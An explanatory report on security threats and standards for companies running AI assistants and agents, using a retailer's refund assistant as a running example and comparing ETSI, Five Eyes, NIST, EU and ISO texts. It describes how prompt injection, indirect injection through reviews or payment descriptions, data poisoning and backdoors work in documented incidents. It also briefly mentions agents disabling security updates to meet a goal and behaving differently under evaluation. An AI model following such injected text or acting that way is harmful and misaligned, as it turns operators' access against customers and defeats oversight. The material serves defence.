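# Security standards and threat detection for companies that run AI systems in production

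## How AI systems in production are built and attacked

An AI system is in production when customers or employees depend on it for real work. Most such systems are now built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use these models to answer customers, sort documents and process claims, so they connect them to their own databases and software. An *AI workload* is the running system and everything it depends on (model, prompts, data stores, tools, credentials and servers). Securing one means stopping outsiders from using it to read data, spend money or make changes that the company never meant to allow.

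The company that runs an AI system, the *operator*, usually did not build the model. A *developer* is the company or person that creates or adapts a model or system. A retailer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic is an operator, but it partly becomes a developer too if it trains the model further on its own chat transcripts. Standards such as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assign duties to roles like these. A developer can change how a model behaves, while an operator mostly cannot but decides what the model reads and which actions it can trigger. Those decisions matter for security because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system with write access to a database (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

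### One request through a support assistant

Take a retailer whose support assistant handles chat and email and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives an order number and asks for a refund.

The retailer controls how that message enters its systems, but not the wording. The login page, web form and mail server attach an identity to the message. In chat the identity comes from a login, while in email it may come from little more than the sender's address, which is weaker evidence.

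Before the message reaches the model, the retailer's application adds a *system prompt* above it, a set of standing instructions written by the retailer or by the vendor that sold it the assistant. The prompt sets out the tone, the refund policy and the available tools. Customers are not supposed to see it, but attackers have ways of extracting it, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise operators to treat a prompt as configuration that may leak and to keep passwords out of it.

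Next, the application searches the retailer's data stores for text relevant to the question and pastes the results into the same prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For the kettle, it might fetch the returns policy, the order record, the courier's delivery note, earlier emails and some product reviews. The retailer hosts all of this text but didn't write all of it. Employees wrote the policy, but a driver typed the delivery note, and anyone with an account could have written the reviews.

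All of it then goes to the model as one long text. If the retailer rents the model, it sends the text, including the customer's name, address and complaint, to servers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider. It also sends a secret key that identifies its account. The developer controls the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and generally decides when a new version replaces the old one. The retailer could instead download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines. The data would then stay on servers the retailer manages, but the retailer would have to check the model file and secure the servers itself.

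The model returns only text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. If a refund looks due, its output contains a *tool call*, which is the name of a function with its arguments, in this case the order number and $39. The retailer's own code reads that request and passes it to the payment system under the retailer's credentials. The retailer has more control at this step than anywhere else in the chain, because ordinary code can check the request before any money moves. It can check whether the order exists, whether it belongs to this customer and whether somebody has already refunded it. The payment system's reply is added to the prompt as more text, and the model may make further calls before it finishes. A system that pursues a goal by acting through other software in this way is an *agent*.

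The customer then receives whatever the model wrote, which could include another customer's details or a link planted by an outsider. A copy of the exchange goes into a log on the retailer's servers or at a monitoring company. Investigators will need that log after an incident, but the personal data in it also makes it worth stealing.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

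The policy, the order record, the reviews and the customer's words all reach the model as a single sequence of *tokens*, or word fragments. The model computes a likely next token from all the earlier ones, and this computation has no built-in separation between commands and information. A sentence in a product review that is addressed to the assistant may therefore steer the output just as the system prompt does. Text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions is called *prompt injection*.

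Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on software. In SQL injection, a web form asks for an order number, the programmer pastes the visitor's entry into a database command, and an attacker types an entry that itself contains a command, which the database runs. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database the structure of the command, with a gap in it, before sending the visitor's entry. The database has already settled what the command is when the entry arrives, so nothing in the entry can become part of it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in the same family and explains why the same fix is hard to apply. Natural language has no grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data, as SQL does, and developers train models to follow instructions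 wherever they appear.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it leads experienced web engineers to expect an equivalent fix. He argues that a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program with wide powers that someone with few powers tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the operator has to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. The two accounts agree about how the attack works and differ only over whether the SQL analogy helps or misleads.

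Developers try to mark the source of each part of the text with role tags, which label it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They also train the model to give each role a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how those tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words never varied, the probe could only learn the effect of the tag. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening, where its results depended more on how the text sounded than on how it was tagged. The probe gave passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with every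 tag removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

The same measurement predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. The gardening test used one fairly small open model, although Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. In their agent experiment, plain injections mostly failed, with success rates of 0–2% for every model but one. They suspect that models have memorised familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from, which would explain why the human testers they cite routinely succeed against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

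*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that turns instructions and data into vectors in one shared space without enforcing a separation between them. The theorem doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become. It also wouldn't apply to an architecture that enforced the separation, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists that separation as an open research problem, "if attainable", and describes most current methods as best-effort heuristics.

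A support assistant also cannot simply ignore instructions from strangers, because acting on requests such as "Please refund my order" is its job. Even a model that recognised every instruction in its input would still have to work out which ones the sender had the right to give.

A patch for prompt injection does less than a patch usually does. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, a set of talk materials from 2025, researchers got a sample customer-service agent built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio to hand over its entire customer database. They received an $8,000 bounty and listed the flaw as fixed, but they said only that the injection they had used no longer worked, so others could still succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks that the company runs on its own browser agent to find exploits to patch. The company conceded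 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, they simply asked the chatbot to send a verification code to their own email address. Meta said in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska that the assistant worked as intended, but a separate piece of code failed to check that the address matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, programmers can close this hole for good by comparing the two addresses, whatever anyone types into the chat. Meta's description is perhaps too generous, because the design gave a chatbot access to password resets without confirming that the address check worked.

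### The main attacks

Attacks on AI workloads differ mostly in what the attacker must already control. The table lists what each attack usually requires and what the attacker usually gains.

| Attack | What happens | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker types instructions to the model | Access to the chat window | Hidden prompts, or actions the operator meant to refuse |
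| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as an email or web page | A place to write that the system will later read | Use of the system's access, often against another user |
| Data poisoning | The attacker tampers with training data or stored documents | A way to add or edit that material | Lasting changes in what the model does or tells people |
| Backdoored model | Hidden behaviour appears only when a trigger is present | A hand in training, adapting or distributing the model | Control on demand over a model that passes normal tests |
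| Stolen model credentials | The attacker uses the operator's secret key or token | A key that the operator shared widely or protected poorly | Model use at the operator's expense, or the agent's access to other systems |
| Model extraction | Mass queries yield enough answers to train an imitation | Access to the model and a budget for queries | A copy of capabilities that somebody else paid for |
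| Leakage of private data | Personal or secret text comes out in answers | Permission to ask questions, and a system that holds too much | Customer records, internal documents, memorised training text |
| Exhaustion of compute or budget | Long inputs, floods of requests or looping tool calls use up capacity | The ability to send requests | An outage, or a large bill for the operator |

*Jailbreaking* usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, such as by producing forbidden content. It overlaps with prompt injection, but a retailer has more to fear from an injected prompt that triggers an unauthorised refund than from a jailbreak that produces offensive text.

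Indirect injection deserves the most attention from operators because the attacker needs no access to the assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description with the other data and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for the security company that ran the test, so they have a product to sell, but the mechanism is easy to follow and the bank is named. The attack as they describe it did not depend on a payment tool, because the harm came from the assistant's answer.

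The retailer's equivalents of that description field are reviews, delivery notes, email attachments and forum posts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report more than $50,000 in bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, from a few weekends of testing support assistants. In one example, an assistant mistakes a stranger's text for staff approval and proceeds with a $4,200 refund. In another, the assistant's search index treats comments on the company's public forum the same as its policy pages, and the assistant cites a stranger's invented discount code as fact. The forum case counts as both data poisoning and a route for indirect injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against treating attack names as exclusive categories, since real attacks often combine several.

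The retailer has less control over poisoned training data and backdoors, because they enter the model before the retailer receives it. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, so good results on standard tests are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Model extraction mainly harms the developer if the retailer only rents the model, but it harms the retailer too once the retailer has paid to adapt one.

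Private data can leak from several places, and each needs its own remedy. A model may have memorised personal details in training, the search step may fetch a document that the customer has no right to see, or a log may hold an entire conversation in plain text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that reducing memorisation does not stop the search step from fetching documents it shouldn't. A password that somebody pasted into the system prompt can still leak even when search is properly restricted.

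### Ordinary attacks on servers, packages and accounts

An AI system is software running on computers, so attackers don't have to target the model itself. They can exploit an unpatched server, slip malicious code into a software package that the system loads, or steal an employee's password. They can also hide malicious code in a model file, because some model files contain code that runs when they are loaded.

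Connections between systems make these attacks worse. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario similar to the retailer's. A company lets an agent sort its support tickets and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and does not have to fool a language model at any stage of the attack. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

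The scenario is invented, but testers have found its elements in working systems. For *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede spent a month attacking two workplace assistants in production and found that they acted through service accounts with far more access than the employee who made the request. The security vendor Rein Security reported a chain of flaws in the shopping assistant of a major retailer it did not name, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Several of the bounties that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe depended on how mail systems and support software establish a person's identity, a problem far older than language models.

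### Prevention, detection and response

Suppose the retailer's assistant has its refund tool and reads one million messages, attachments, reviews and delivery notes a month written by people outside the company. Suppose 1,000 of these items are malicious, meaning they contain instructions intended to divert the assistant. The *base rate* of attacks, their share of all items, is then 0.1%.

These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and a real retailer's rate could be many times higher or lower. The attacks themselves are real. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals are developing tools for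 this purpose. The refund tool is also a bold assumption, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying out money hardly fits that description.

*Prevention* is anything that stops an attack from succeeding, such as a model that resists injected instructions or code that refuses a refund on somebody else's order. If prevention defeated 98% of the malicious items, 20 a month would still get through. *Detection* means noticing the attacks that get through, or the failed attempts that came before them. People cannot do this by reading everything, because a million items a month at one minute each would take more than 16,000 hours, the full-time work of about a hundred employees. *Response* means stopping an attack once the operator knows about it, limiting the harm and repairing what can be repaired.

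Meta failed to prevent the attacks because the address check was missing, and it was then slow to detect them. According to the Maine Attorney General's listing, the breach began on 17 April 2026, Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later, and 20,225 people were affected. Meta responded much more quickly once it knew. It says it switched off the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty path, and made the affected accounts go through a new identity check. The retailer could turn off only refunds and let the assistant keep answering questions about kettles, if it had built the assistant to allow this.

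## What security standards require of companies that deploy AI

A retailer that lets an AI support assistant issue refunds has no single set of security rules to follow. The most detailed requirements are in a voluntary European standard. The strictest advice comes from the cyber security agencies of five governments and is not binding. The United States is still preparing two frameworks. The laws that bind the retailer apply to its customer data whether or not it uses AI.

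### The European baseline

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. It had published an earlier version as a technical specification that April, then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries before making it a full European Standard, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standard, so a company operating in several European countries can work from one text. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the content partly to the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, which is due for an update to match.

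Most of the duties fall on developers and operators. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. At the retailer, they might be the team that runs the customer database. End-users include both customers and employees, and the last group covers people and technologies that the system doesn't affect directly. One company can hold several roles. A vendor that installs the assistant under contract is an operator too, and a retailer that writes its own prompts and connects its own tools is probably also a developer, because ETSI counts anyone who adapts a "model and/or system". It would then have to keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts.

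The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

- **Secure design:** train staff about AI threats, design for security as well as performance, assess threats and manage risks, and keep humans responsible.
- **Secure development:** track and protect assets, secure the infrastructure, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
- **Secure deployment:** inform and support end-users and others affected.
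- **Secure maintenance:** supply updates and patches, and monitor the system's behaviour.
- **Secure end of life:** dispose of data and models properly.

ETSI's development chapter covers the asset inventory, the incident plan, the rules on suppliers and the tests before launch. The phase names can mislead an operator, since a retailer that rents its model might reasonably skip a chapter on development.

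### What an operator shall do and what it should do

The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". The table lists the provisions that matter most to an operator.

| Subject | The operator shall | The operator should |
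|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keep a comprehensive list of its assets and the connections between them | |
| Permissions | Grant the system only the access its function needs, and assess the risk of that access | |
| Suppliers | Carry out due diligence on outside providers and components | Make sure the provider follows the standard |
| Poorly documented or poorly secured models | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with end-users | |
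| Testing | Re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use, and test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Incidents | Create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan | Make sure it can restore a known good state, and support end-users during and after an incident |
| Human oversight | Build and maintain technical measures for oversight wherever it relies on oversight to control a risk | Build in the ability for humans to oversee the system |
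| Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs, and watch for changes in performance |

For the retailer, the inventory would list the model and its version, the system prompt, the search index, the refund tool and the key to the payment system. It is useful mainly because it records how these parts connect. An employee who has to write down what goes into the search index will notice if it contains both comments from the public forum and the returns policy. Mixing the two led to the invented discount code that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire described.

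The permissions rule is the standard's main protection against a hijacked assistant. The assistant needs to read the order of the customer it is talking to, but not other customers' orders. ETSI sets no limit itself and requires the operator to decide how much access the assistant needs to each system it connects to.

ETSI requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented model to justify the choice and to share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form. The justification is usually easy to write, because ETSI's own example of an acceptable reason is that no other supplier existed. But a retailer's end-users are its customers, and few retailers would want to explain to them publicly why they chose a poorly documented model.

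The standard requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to pass that information on to end-users. Since nobody has resolved prompt injection, a retailer that followed the standard closely would warn its customers that text written by strangers might influence its AI assistant's answers.

Because operators must re-run evaluations, they can't simply accept the developer's published scores. The protections are weaker after launch. When a developer makes a major update, ETSI recommends but does not require that the developer treat it as a new model and test it again, and that the developer help operators prepare, for instance by offering a preview or keeping several versions available. The operator, however, must tell end-users before it updates a model, which is hard to do if the developer replaces the model without notice. A retailer would need to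 get advance notice written into its contract.

### Mandatory logs and optional analysis

An operator "shall log system and user actions" for purposes that include incident investigations. The next provision, on analysing those logs to detect anomalies and security breaches, is a recommendation ("should"), as are the other two provisions under the same principle, on monitoring the system's internal states and its performance. A retailer could therefore meet every monitoring requirement without reading its logs, even if they contained a complete record of an ongoing attack.

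Meta discovered the Instagram account thefts more than six weeks after they began. Logs that nobody examines would not shorten such a delay; they would only help investigators reconstruct what happened afterwards.

There are some reasons to require logs but only recommend analysing them. An assessor can quickly check whether logs exist, while "analysis" could mean anything from a monthly glance to a staffed monitoring centre. A small company whose assistant only answers questions about opening hours may not need much analysis. ETSI also requires operators to manage their security risks and test an incident plan, and it's hard to see how the retailer could do either well without looking at its logs. But this argument relies on the standard's purpose rather than its wording, and an operator that wants to save money can point out that the standard says only that it "should" analyse its logs.

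The payment card industry's data security standard, however, which card companies impose on merchants by contract, requires daily reviews of the logs from systems that handle card data. The retailer may therefore have to read its payment system's logs every day, while ETSI's requirements allow it to leave the logs of the assistant that triggers the payments unread.

### How an operator shows that it conforms

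ETSI left assessment to a companion document, TS 104 216, which is meant to guide assessors in evaluating AI systems against each provision. In January 2026, techUK described it as still in development. The guide matters because some provisions are much harder to assess than others. An assessor can easily check whether the inventory, the incident plan and the published policy for reporting vulnerabilities exist. But operators and developers also have to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and two competent assessors could disagree about that given the same test results.

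ETSI has also published an implementation guide, TR 104 128, which explains the requirements without adding to them. Its worked examples include a company's chatbot for customer interactions, which is close to the retailer's case and probably the best place for the retailer to start.

A one-off assessment also goes out of date because the system keeps changing. If the retailer passes in March and the developer replaces the model in May, the result describes an assistant that is no longer in use. ETSI (2026) made this argument when it launched TS 104 008, a specification for automated and continuing assessment of AI systems, including their security. This approach suits a rented model well, but somebody must first decide what the automated checks should measure.

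### The Five Eyes advice on agents

EN 304 223 contains little specific to agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, is almost entirely about them. It sorts the risks into five categories.

*Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. *Design and configuration* risks come from careless set-up, as with the support-ticket agent whose scheduling component nobody had reviewed.

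*Behaviour* risks arise when an agent does something nobody wanted, with or without an attacker. An agent that has to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. *Structural* risks come from connecting many parts, so that one agent's false output becomes another agent's input. *Accountability* risks arise when a decision has passed through several agents, each with its own partial log, and nobody can establish which of them made the error.

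These categories overlap a good deal, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify incidents. At the retailer, a refund triggered by text injected into a review would be a behaviour risk, made worse by a privilege problem, and perhaps by an accountability problem if the logs don't record which review contained the text.

The agencies recommend that operators give the system little access and autonomy at first, add more in phases, and set it to stop and call a human when it is uncertain. They also advise that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could include "no approval needed" in the injected text.

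Their best-known advice is blunter. Organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

### Should companies keep agents to low-risk tasks?

Some companies have gone further. Meta's assistant could start a password reset, and Bunq's assistant reads customers' bank transactions. American bank supervisors seem to expect more such uses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners that covers AI in payments, credit decisions and customer service (OCC (2026)). The framework includes risk tiers and controls that keep a human involved, which give banks a way to do consequential work with AI. These examples don't show how common such uses are, and the OCC's framework covers AI in general as well as agents, but they are still hard to reconcile with a rule that would exclude most of banking.

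The main reason for the advice is that agents are hard to test. The agencies say current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation. If a company can't measure how often its agent will fail, it makes sense to use the agent only where a failure would do little harm. Meta's experience supports this, since a customer can't undo the exposure of private messages.

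One objection is that the agencies never define "low-risk", and a task's risk depends heavily on the controls around it. Suppose 20 malicious items a month get past the retailer's defences and each triggers one refund. If every refund could reach $4,200, the retailer could lose $84,000 a month. If ordinary code capped unapproved refunds at $50, it could lose at most $1,000 a month. The retailer could further reduce attackers' incentive by sending refunds only to the card that paid for the order. With these controls, the same task might fairly count as low-risk.

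The guidance is also not entirely consistent. It recommends that several agents and a human all approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody gave agents high-stakes work. The conclusion partly resolves this. There, the agencies tie their caution to the current immaturity of standards and evaluations, and advise companies to begin with low-risk tasks. Read that way, the guidance allows companies to move beyond those tasks as evidence builds up.

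The retailer will find "non-sensitive" the harder condition to meet. A cap on refunds doesn't protect names, addresses and order histories, and a support assistant is of little use if it can't look up orders. Taken literally, the advice would rule out nearly every assistant of this kind. It works better as a burden of proof on the retailer, which should let the assistant take an action or see a category of data only when it can name something outside the model that limits the damage.

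### NIST's unfinished frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two documents that could matter to operators. Neither was final by late 2026.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as IR 8596, adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a widely used list of security outcomes that companies aim for. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile on 16 December 2025. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Securing AI systems concerns the retailer most, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that customer service is among the draft's examples. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST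 held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the preliminary draft and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The second document builds on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use and many companies adopt by choice. An *overlay* selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, covering assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The retailer would want the ones for assistants and single agents. The newest draft on the project's page, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. A retailer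 could use it for a fraud-scoring model, but it contains little about refunds and prompt injection.

Both projects changed their names in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September instructed federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The overlays project changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, and the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. Only the terminology has changed, so an ordinary support chatbot is now an "SI system" in new federal documents. NIST has not altered the documents it had already issued, so a compliance officer looking for guidance has to search under both names.

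Three newer publications fill some of the gaps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft dated 9 November, gives a taxonomy of attacks and ways to mitigate them. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft offers common terms that other standards can use but sets no requirements for operators. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists an update of NIST's general incident response guide as future work.

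The third is closer to operational advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST issued in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A refund that the retailer's assistant issues because of a planted review falls outside this definition, since an attacker instructed it, and the retailer would need to plan for it separately.

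### What the law requires

European standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. ETSI promotes EN 304 223 as aligned with European legislation and "positioned to support" the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a *harmonised* standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published for that purpose. Alignment alone does not give a standard that status, and the Estonian national catalogue's entry for EN 304 223 shows "None" under directives and regulations. A joint committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act.

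The Act's cyber security duty, in Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must deal with data poisoning, tampered models, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. A *provider* is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that only uses a high-risk system is a *deployer*, with duties that include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system's operation and keeping logs. The Act therefore makes some monitoring of high-risk systems compulsory, whereas ETSI's standard does not.

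High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A retailer's support assistant that handles refunds isn't on the list, so Article 15 probably won't apply to it. The same retailer could fall under the Act's high-risk rules if it used AI to screen job applicants or to decide which customers may buy on credit.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, the *National Law Review* reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Until those dates, companies can use Article 15 to prepare, but regulators can't enforce it.

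General law already applies to the assistant. If the retailer serves people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation obliges it to protect their personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and to test regularly whether those measures work. It makes no difference whether the data leaks through a chatbot or a stolen laptop. In the United States, Meta's notices to the attorneys general of Maine and Nebraska came under state laws on data breaches that are equally indifferent to AI. (The deadlines for such notices belong with incident response.)

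The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly affects the retailer as a buyer, because it sets security duties for companies that make software and connected devices. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for standards under the act. The UK is considering a measure more specific to AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow in later legislation.

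Voluntary standards can gain force indirectly. ETSI recommends that operators make sure their providers follow EN 304 223. If a large customer writes this into a contract, the provider has to comply or lose the business. Regulators may also treat a well-known framework as a measure of reasonable care. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) raises this possibility for the NIST profile. KPMG sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in saying this, but a retailer explaining a breach to a regulator would still rather have followed a recognised framework.

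### ISO standards and the OWASP lists

ISO/IEC 42001, which companies often mention alongside these texts, has a different purpose. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments and regular internal reviews. Certification bodies such as BSI (2026) employ auditors to certify companies against it. A certificate shows that a supplier has a working process for governing AI, but not that its assistant would resist an instruction injected into a delivery note.

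ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and how to deal with them. It had reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. Because it is guidance, engineers can consult it, but companies can't be certified against it.

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free material on software security, maintains several lists of the ten most important risks. One covers applications built on language models, and another, dated 2026, covers agents. When the retailer's engineers design the refund tool, they can go through such a list and ask how each risk might arise. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's material for this purpose, together with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI. They also warn that existing frameworks may miss some attacks unique to agents. A supplier's claim of "OWASP compliance" means very little, because the lists describe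 risks and set no pass mark.

### The missing numbers

None of the texts on AI sets a maximum rate of successful attacks. Suppose two retailers each receive 1,000 malicious items a month. One stops 98% of them and the other 90%, so 20 get through at the first and 100 at the second. Both could have an inventory, a tested incident plan and a written risk assessment, and claim to conform to EN 304 223. ETSI also allows operators to weigh controls against their cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". A company that tolerates more risk may therefore do less, although its customers bear part of the consequences and had no say in how much risk it accepts.

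The usual argument for leaving numerical limits out of standards is that they would soon be out of date. Participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile discussed how to keep the profile stable over time, and a figure tied to this year's attacks would make that harder. A more serious problem is that a limit could give false assurance. If a standard had capped the success rate of familiar injections at 2%, most of the models in Ye and colleagues' agent experiment would have passed, and their operators would have been certified without any assurance against a skilled human attacker.

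That argument works against a fixed attack success rate, but it doesn't justify having no numbers. ETSI can keep the principles in one document and put measurements in another that it revises more often, which is roughly how EN 304 223 relates to its planned assessment guide. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes 18 metrics that ETSI has already published for the quality of data in AI systems, and tests of them on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias. The AI Act also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for the levels that Article 15 leaves open.

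A standard could also require operators to state the largest payment an agent can make without human approval, how long it takes to switch off a tool, and how soon somebody looks at an alert. These numbers would stay meaningful when new kinds of injection appear because they don't depend on how clever attackers become. Without waiting for ETSI, the retailer can write "no unapproved refund above $50" and "refunds off within 15 minutes" into its own risk assessment, which gives an auditor something to test.

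The table sets out where each text stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Legal force | Main audience | What an assessor can test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Developers, operators and data custodians | Whether documents and processes exist; resistance to attack is a matter of judgement | Adopted December 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 216 | Voluntary | Assessors of EN 304 223 | Intended to supply the method of assessment | In development in January 2026 |
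| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Advice | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Little, because "low-risk" has no definition | Published May 2026 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Voluntary | Organisations that use or defend against AI | Progress towards outcomes that the company chooses | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
| NIST SP 800-53 overlays | Voluntary for companies | Users and developers of AI systems | Potentially a good deal, since they select specific controls | Concept paper and one outline |
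| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Voluntary | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Whether the practices are in place | Published October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | "Appropriate" security, with benchmarks still to come | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Binding | Anyone handling personal data within its scope | Security appropriate to the risk, judged case by case | In force |
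| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Organisations that develop or use AI | The management process, through certification | Published |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary | Security staff and engineers | Not designed for certification | Draft international standard in 2025 |
| OWASP top-ten lists | None | Engineers and testers | Whether a design considers each risk | Published, with periodic revisions |

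## Assessing the security of a model and its provider

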